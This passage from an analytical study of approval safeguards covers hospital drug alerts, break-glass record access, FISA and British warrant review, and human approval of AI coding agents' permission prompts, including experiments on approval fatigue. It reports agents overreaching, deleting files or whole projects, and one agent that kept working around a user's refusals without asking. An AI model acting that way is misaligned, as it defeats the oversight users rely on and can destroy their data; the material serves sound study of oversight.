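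Hard stops can also delay urgent treatment. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial of a hard stop that blocked nearly all orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors who met the hard stop dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the hard stop delayed necessary treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin, and the researchers ended the trial early.

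Four of the 194 hard stops, about 2%, led to delays. The trial was too short to show whether the hard stop prevented enough bleeding to make up for those delays, but it did show that even a well-known interaction has exceptions urgent enough to make a hard stop dangerous. A hard stop therefore makes most sense for orders that are almost never right. The Shanghai hospital used it for less than 3% of the prescriptions it flagged.

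### Opening records without permission

Hospitals face a similar choice with patients' records, except that the barrier protects privacy. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), the doctoral thesis of the Norwegian computer scientist Lillian Røstad, explains why hospitals let clinicians bypass access rules. Nobody can predict exactly who will need a patient's record, and in a crisis it is worse for a doctor to lack information than to see too much. Hospitals therefore tend to grant access when it is unclear whether someone should have it, while most security systems refuse.

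Norwegian hospitals have two ways around the normal rules. Emergency access, the equivalent of breaking the glass, is for a real crisis. A broader exception, *aktualisering*, is for ordinary work that the rules don't cover, such as answering a call from a former patient. With either one, the employee gives a reason, gets access without anyone's approval and leaves an entry in a log.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs and concluded that staff used exceptions to access controls too often for them to count as exceptions. The counts in Røstad's thesis show that emergencies do not explain this finding. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to health records, reports these counts and adds later ones from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway.

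| | Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month | Sørlandet, August and September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| General exception | 54,096 | 33,397 |
| Emergency access | 67 | 180 |

In central Norway, the general exception accounted for 17% of all record openings. Emergency access accounted for about 0.02%, based on the same counts (Hystad gives 0.07%, which doesn't match them). The general exception, the milder of the two, became part of the daily routine, and its existence may explain why emergency access stayed rare. Without it, staff who needed a record for ordinary work would have had to claim an emergency or go without.

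At Sørlandet, the most common reason for using the exception was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 uses, followed by questions from another clinician treating the patient. Staff also used it 4,375 times to supply documents to insurers, courts and public bodies. The 588 secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each over the two months, while the 452 senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. This looks more like clerical work for which nobody had set up normal access than curiosity about patients.

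When access rules block people from doing a routine part of their job, the block works like a false alert, and people learn that it means nothing. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the exception to the access rules didn't consciously choose which reason to select. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the exception irritating, and the other half said that you get used to it.

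### Logs that nobody can check

The case for letting people override an access barrier depends on later review. But at five minutes each, reviewing the 54,096 exceptions logged in one month in central Norway would take about 4,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 28 people. Reviewers would also have little information to work with, since the reasons recorded were often uninformative or came from a standard list, as Røstad and Edsberg found. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, concluded that checking even a few percent of the exceptions at a large hospital would be a very big job.

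Little had improved by 2014, when Norway's national auditor examined four hospital trusts. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that the software accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop. None of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, although their procedures required it. They mostly checked when a patient asked, so the auditors thought discovering snooping would be almost a matter of chance. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's exception also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours without requiring them to give a reason.

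In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 14% and 18% of health workers admitted that they had read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. Software that looks for suspicious patterns has found far fewer cases. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital, it analyzed 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up on 29. The surveys covered whole careers and the trial covered a limited period, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the software probably missed many cases, because a nurse who looks up a neighbor can leave the same trace as a nurse doing her job.

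Logging may still deter people who don't know how rarely anyone reads the logs, but it also deters some legitimate use. In one of the surveys, 5% of respondents said they had avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In the other, 15% agreed at least partly that they had done this. A hospital that rarely reviews its logs can therefore discourage staff from reading records they need without preventing much misuse.

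American hospitals have a similar problem of scale. The University of Michigan's health system collected more than four million log records in a week, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They used software to look for an innocent explanation for each access, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, and left only the rest for people to examine. The method could explain over 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026). If the same share applied to a week of Michigan's log records, up to 240,000 would be left. An appointment also doesn't prove that the doctor needed everything they read.

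Hospitals can make review more manageable by putting the barrier around only certain records. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, describes using break-glass access to protect employees who are patients at their own hospital, since colleagues may be tempted to look at their records. A colleague must authenticate again and document a specific reason to open one of these records, and a security or compliance officer tracks each access. The officer can track every access because the barrier covers relatively few people.

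### Emergency surveillance under FISA

FISA's emergency provision also lets the government act first, but it requires later review by making the Attorney General apply for a court order within seven days. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section, the Attorney General must first determine that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify a normal order. The surveillance must end once it has produced the information the government wanted or after seven days without an order, whichever comes first.

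If the government doesn't get an order, it loses the evidence and can't use or disclose information about Americans in any other way without their consent. The Attorney General can approve an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. A Norwegian nurse who gave only a full stop as the reason for opening a record faced no comparable deadline, and usually nobody would ever ask about it.

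FISA can require a judge's decision on every emergency because there are so few cases. The government filed 254 final applications for surveillance and searches in 2025, while staff in central Norway used the general exception about 1,800 times a day. A hospital couldn't send each of those to a judge, or even to a supervisor. Emergency access alone would be easier to review this way, since the eight hospitals together had only 67 cases in a month. Under Norway's health security code, hospitals are already supposed to follow up each one as a deviation from normal procedure.

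Compulsory review has its own weaknesses. The judge in an emergency case still hears only from the government, and an omission is as hard to notice after the surveillance has started as before. The government can also listen until the deadline before it has to justify itself. Congress set that deadline at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

A late refusal also achieves less in a hospital than in a court, which can at least exclude the evidence. A hospital can discipline an employee for reading a neighbor's psychiatric history, but the employee will still know what it says. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert can't take back a drug the patient has already swallowed.

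## How people handle permission prompts from AI agents

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes software by reading and editing files and running commands on the developer's computer, using the results to decide what to do next. Many stop before a potentially risky action and wait for the developer to approve it. A busy developer can face dozens or hundreds of these permission prompts a day. Most are for harmless commands, much as most drug alerts are for harmless prescriptions.

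### What the developer sees

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent can read and search the shop's files without approval. In manual mode, it needs approval to change a file or run most commands. After changing the code, it wants to run the shop's automated tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer then sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`), and up to four possible answers:

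- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions instead of the developer.
- No.

The developer can add a comment when approving or refusing a request. If they refuse with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. If they refuse without one, the agent usually stops.

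A developer answering an AI agent's permission prompt sees the actual command that will run, whereas a judge reading a FISA application gets only the government's account of the facts. This helps only if the developer can work out what the command will do.

Choosing "don't ask again" turns a single approval into a standing rule. A rule for a command covers every later session in the same project, while a rule for file changes lasts until the session ends. A rule for `npm test` is fairly narrow, but a rule for every command that begins with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

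Many users have rules this broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The approval rates below leave out the actions these users had stopped reviewing.

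### Commands and plans

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. By August the company's figure was 97%. The increase may be because users became less careful, or because the agent made fewer requests that anyone would want to refuse.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the FISC, the rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, almost all of the 3% that users refuse must be commands they disliked for some other reason.

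The selection effect is probably weaker here than in court, because a coding agent has little reason to hold back a request that the user might refuse. The high approval rate probably has more to do with how routine most programming commands are.

Users are much harder to please when the agent shows them a plan, which is a description of what it intends to do before it changes anything. They reject 39% of plans. There are several likely reasons for the difference:

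- A plan is written in ordinary language and covers the whole task, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A command is one small step, often in a notation that takes effort to read.
- A plan usually comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. A command prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else.
- Rejecting a plan is a normal way to improve it, and it can save an hour of work in the wrong direction. Rejecting a routine command mostly causes delay.
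- Plans probably need changing more often than commands do.

Developers' reasons for intervening fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can see a misunderstood task or a poor approach in a plan.

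The 39% therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. A user can reject a plan over a matter of taste and still overlook a line about deleting a database.

Experience also changes how people supervise the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

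Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users usually interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. They did so most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user watching the agent can stop it from spending an hour on the wrong approach, but may be too slow to stop a command that deletes a folder in half a second.

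### The 1,053-tester experiment

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked with the agent in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The experimenters also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer used in auto mode.

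The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
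| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

About one in ten commands (110) got past both the tester and the software reviewer. Testers were more likely to miss commands that the reviewer also missed. They caught 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well throughout the session.

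Someone who rubber-stamps prompts would refuse dangerous and ordinary commands at the same rate. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts in real use. If the testers refused ordinary commands about as often, then those who met the dangerous command early were paying some attention, since 17% of them refused it. Those who met it after 50 prompts were hardly distinguishable from people who refuse commands at random. This comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands.

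The drop from 17% to 5% is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in AI permission prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a comparison between different people, and the post doesn't specify whether the experimenters chose the command's position at random. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can also explain only some of the approvals, because even if all testers had stayed at 17%, they would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands.

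### How far to trust the 13.6%

With more than a thousand testers, chance is not a serious concern. Their true catch rate under these conditions was very likely between 11% and 16%. It is harder to tell whether developers behave the same way at work.

The testers had no files of their own to lose and may reasonably have thought that nothing in the practice environment mattered. They were probably less careful than they would be at work, where approving a command could delete a customer database. In a survey described below, 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

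The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on which behavior. That could have made them more careful or more focused on finishing the coding task. The net effect of these conditions is unknown.

Anthropic makes the automated reviewer and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The results also don't include how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands, so it didn't get its high score by blocking nearly everything.

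Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference can't be credited to the reviewer alone, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

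The main conclusion would be wrong only if the testers were very unrepresentative. Even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

People did much better in a preregistered study, whose author publicly committed to the main analyses before collecting the data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. The screen described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

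Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four decided on only ten actions, after an AI model had let the other eight through. The ten included all seven overreaching ones.
- Thirty-five wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

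The table shows how often participants approved each overreaching action when the assistant asked them.

| Overreaching action | Asked about every action | Model filtered the requests | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
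| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who were asked about every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40%) and refused the other 60%. They refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Rubber-stamping would not produce such a large gap between the two refusal rates.

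Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. A user might be glad that the assistant called the airport without being asked. With that action excluded, participants approved 32% of the overreaching requests.

Writing rules in advance made things worse. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant tried to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw. Another 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 of 245 (60%) went ahead.

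Part of the difference may arise because the strictest participants chose "never" and so dropped out of the count, leaving more permissive ones to answer the prompts. This can't explain all of it, because the 60% includes everyone in the group and is still well above 40%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan notes that the study can't identify the cause. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, although one let through considerably more overreach.

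Choosing "ask" can still let overreach through, as it did in the private information category. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any necessary task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those 23 couldn't know in advance which requests would come, so keeping the decision open was understandable, but they then approved most of the requests.

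The groups were small, and Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote rules, which weakened the random assignment. The results were similar among participants recruited before then. As in Anthropic's experiment, nobody risked real money or data.

### Why one group caught 60% and the other 14%

The two studies asked people to do quite different things:

| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's study, asked about every action |
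|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Main job | Coding | Supervising the assistant |
| Bad requests | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| What made a request bad | It was clearly dangerous | It went beyond the user's tasks |
| Description of the action | A command | Plain language |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 60% |
| Sound requests refused | Not reported | About 6% |

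Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, so the fairest comparison is with testers who saw the dangerous command early. Those testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Participants in Yan's study who answered ten prompts caught slightly less overreach than those who answered 18, though the difference could easily be chance.

The frequency of bad requests probably matters more. When seven of 18 requests are bad, a participant soon learns to expect them, whereas a tester who has approved 30 harmless commands expects the next to be harmless too. In the visual search experiments described earlier, people missed more targets as targets became rarer.

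It also matters whether judging requests is a person's main task. Yan's participants had no other task, and before they started, they answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have made them more cautious. The testers were trying to get code written, and each prompt interrupted that work.

The wording may also have helped, because users can see what is at stake in "Read private messages" but have to decode a shell command. The testers were professionals and the commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

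In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved about 73% of requests, far below the 97% for Claude Code. Most of that difference comes from the mix of requests, since someone who made every decision correctly in the study would have approved only 61%.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Many developers say they don't read every prompt carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

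A third also said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, and said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

The complaint that prompts take too much time is reasonable. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes about 17 minutes. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, that is nearly three hours of reading for each dangerous command. As with drug alerts, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the command would have done.

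Practitioners try to save their attention for the prompts that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. This strategy is sensible if people notice which requests are unusual, but the 1,053 testers mostly didn't, even though each dangerous command should have stood out from the harmless ones around it.

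Self-reports probably make approvers look more careful than they are. Judges in the 1984 study of search warrants also thought their reviews took longer than they did. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests why people don't notice their own lapses. In this small experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes defective. They readily noticed that something was wrong when a defect made a test fail, but when the faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the defect and felt highly confident. The experiment was about reviewing code, but a developer who approves a dangerous command may also see no sign of trouble until much later.

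Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review has an obvious purpose for developers, who will have to work with the code later, but a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

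Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts, although adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents didn't remove the difference. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

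Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of the changes to a file) were less likely to skip close review of four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Having something concrete to check may help, but it is equally possible that more thorough people do both.

These surveys don't show how common each habit is among all developers. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were, for example, incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast.

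### What a refusal achieves

A refusal may also achieve less than the user expects. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a coding agent while looking for a bug. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently using a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

After a judge refuses a warrant application, the applicant can submit it in another form, but that judge or another one usually has to approve the new version. When a developer refuses a coding agent's command, the agent can sometimes reach the same result with an action that needs no approval. This is useful if the developer objected only to the method, because the agent may find a safer one. If the developer objected to the result, refusing one command may not prevent it. Salerno and colleagues recommend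 letting developers rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests to approve automatically, but repeated approvals may not reflect the user's preferences. If the user was clicking through prompts to meet a deadline, such a system would learn to approve requests that the user hadn't carefully considered.

### Too many prompts, or too little in them

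Public reports of accidents suggest that prompts fail both because there are too many and because they explain too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Some agents had erased entire drives or home folders.

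The approval step contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. (Some cases involved both problems.)

Permission prompts can be hard to read even when the task is simple. In one case, a user told OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user had to decode the whole line to learn that it would change one word. The "don't ask again" option covered `sed -i`, a command that can also edit other files.

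Short commands can be just as uninformative. A prompt to run a script shows the script's name but not its contents, so a developer who reads every word still doesn't know what they are approving. If the script is harmful, the request has a hidden defect, like a FISA application that leaves something out. The developer could read the script, but that takes far longer than reading the prompt.

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so the testers could have caught them by reading them. If some bad requests in real use look harmless, people will catch an even smaller share of those.

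Users who find the prompts unbearable may turn off a protection they later need. One person turned off an agent's delete protection so it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of some or all data, or another irreversible effect.

These reports show that reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem, because in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, a fully rested user could have made the same mistake. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, since people rarely write about the times when a prompt prevented an accident.

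### Trained approvers and rare requests

None of these studies tested trained security staff who receive a few important requests a month. Such staff wouldn't have answered 50 prompts in the past hour, so they should avoid the drop from 17% to 5%. They could also spend ten minutes on a request without falling behind. If the request came with a readable explanation of what the agent would do and why, it would be more like a plan than a routine command.

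A short queue doesn't guarantee attention, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If nearly all the requests are sound, a bad one will be just as unexpected as it was for the testers. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to think that working on dangerous systems is enough to make people careful. Judges have legal training and a clear duty to read warrant applications, yet many still approve them within three minutes.

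Training could help if approvers learned what to check and could see the evidence, such as the logs behind a request. The 1,053 testers were professionals, but Anthropic doesn't mention training them to review permission requests.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, after the experiment, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice assumes that people pay more attention when the stakes are high, which the experiment couldn't test because it took place in a practice environment.

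## What a second approver adds

Under dual authorization, a bad request has to get past two people instead of one. If each of them catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the pair should catch about 25%. That figure assumes that their mistakes are independent. But two approvers often read the same summary, and each knows that someone else is checking.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

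An approver with catch rate *c* misses a share 1 − *c* of the bad requests. If two such approvers err independently, both miss a share (1 − *c*)², so:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

The table shows what happens to an approver who would catch 13.6% alone.

| Behavior of the two approvers | Catch rate of each | Catch rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 13.6% | 25% |
| The second copies the first | 13.6% | 13.6% |
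| Both relax, but judge independently | 8% | 15% |
| Both relax further | 5% | 10% |

Two approvers judge independently only if each examines the evidence without knowing the other's answer, and the requests that fool one are no more likely than others to fool the other. The second approver may instead treat the signature already on the form as a reason to sign, or both may put in less effort because the other is there. If each catches 8% of the requests that should be refused, the pair catches little more than one attentive approver would alone, and below about 7% each it catches less.

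Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between independence and copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models that judge the same claims, and it works for any two approvers. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of bad requests that each one misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they err independently. Then:

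share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Correlated errors do proportionally more harm when the approvers are good. If two approvers each miss 10% of bad requests, both would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 3.7% if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. If each misses 86.4%, the same correlation raises the share both miss from 75% to 78%.

Two approvers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have the same information. In the earlier example, the judge caught 90% of visible defects, but half of the bad applications had hidden ones, so the judge caught only about 45% of bad applications. A second, equally careful judge who reads the same application raises the share caught to only about 50%. To do much better, the second judge would need evidence that the first one lacked.

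A second approver also refuses some sound requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 3% of these and they err independently, the pair refuses about 6%, and every request has to wait for both.

### The British double lock

In Britain, the most intrusive surveillance warrants need two approvals, an arrangement called the double lock. When MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept someone's calls, a government minister first decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect, except in urgent cases. When the police want to hack a suspect's phone, a chief constable usually makes the first decision instead of a minister.

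The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to review the first approver's conclusions using the principles that courts apply when someone challenges a government decision. The commissioner doesn't decide the request afresh.

The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the warrants they considered that year:

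| Type of warrant | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking of a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Large datasets about many people | 159 | 1 |
| Other | 289 | 0 |
| Total | 6,543 | 10 |

The commissioners also refused three of 144 requests to keep legally privileged material, bringing the total refusals for 2024 to 13. Refusals were also few in 2023 and earlier, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

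The approval rate for warrants was therefore 99.85%. In 93 cases, a commissioner asked the applicant for clarification, and most of these ended in approval after the applicant supplied more information or revised the application. Even if all 93 concerned warrants, commissioners queried only 1.4% of warrants, whereas the FISC changed or denied 39% of applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. British commissioners may have less to correct, because a minister or police chief has already approved what they see. They may also defer to that first approver. We can't tell from these counts which explanation is right, because they begin after the first approval.

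The commissioners don't always agree with the first approver, since they stopped ten warrants that a minister or police chief had accepted. Whether ten is a lot depends on how many bad warrants reached them.

The commissioners can get their own advice from IPCO's lawyers, its panel of technology experts and its inspectors, who carried out 393 inspections of public authorities in 2024. An inspector might know that a particular agency tends to describe its sources carelessly, which a minister might not. But both approvers get most of the facts of a case from the agency that wants the warrant, and the agency can be wrong or misleading.

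Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* that the High Court had concluded in July 2025 that MI5 misled the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the court itself and a tribunal in a case about an informant known as Agent X. MI5 gave the evidence in a lawsuit, not a warrant application, but the case shows that the commissioner, a senior judge with inspectors, can be misled too. The commissioner can also have trouble getting documents. In 2023, the foreign secretary became the first public authority to refuse to hand some over, and released them only in September 2024.

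An agency can also mislead both approvers without knowing it. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, used a method of finding suspects that proved unreliable for one unusual app. In a few cases the method wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism, and police stopped people at ports or airports five times as a result. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. If a warrant application had relied on such a lead, both the minister and the judge would have had little reason to doubt it.

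### Two nurses checking one drug

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "That's five milliliters, isn't it?" and the second agrees. Both checks leave the same two signatures in the record.

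Direct observation suggests that independent checks are very rare. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Westbrook's team watched nurses give medicines. The nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, had no significant benefit over a check by one nurse, so a hospital that counted signatures would have overestimated how well its safeguard was working.

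Other evidence on whether double-checks reduce errors is mixed. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues summarize, found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more encouraging. It found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses when staff double-checked the prescription. Of 260 double-checked prescriptions, 11 had omitted doses. However, nurses may skip double-checks on the busiest shifts, when they are also most likely to miss a dose, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. A missing dose is also easier to notice than a wrong calculation, so even a primed check might reveal it.

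Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the process as "performative at best". The wards often lacked the staff and time for a second nurse to start from the beginning. Some nurses also thought a fresh check was pointless when they knew the patient and the dose hadn't changed. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is usually correct, just as doctors are usually correct to override a familiar alert, but it fails when something has changed.

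People also skip most of the double-check in a hospital simulation full of deliberate mistakes. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant completed one of the check's seven items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

### Why two approvers check less than one

Some relaxation is a rational response to having a colleague. As with drug alerts, a lone approver's check is worthwhile when *pL* (the share of bad requests times the harm from missing one) is greater than *k*, the effort of checking. If a colleague will catch a share *c* of the bad requests anyway, the check makes a difference only to the rest, so it is worthwhile only when:

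*p*(1 − *c*)*L* > *k*

An approver who believes a colleague catches 90% of bad requests will see only a tenth of the usual benefit in checking. But the colleague may be reasoning the same way, in which case each overestimates how much the other is checking.

A second approver also sees fewer bad requests. If five of 100 requests are bad and the first approver refuses four of them, the second sees one bad request among 96. The visual search experiments suggest that bad requests are easier to miss when they are rarer.

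According to Zhao and colleagues, junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and responsibility may shift between the two checkers. Each checker can cite the other's signature if something goes wrong.

The classic evidence for this effect comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening. If two people each have a 62% chance of acting, and they act independently, the chance that at least one goes for help is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, almost the same as for one person who thinks nobody else is listening.

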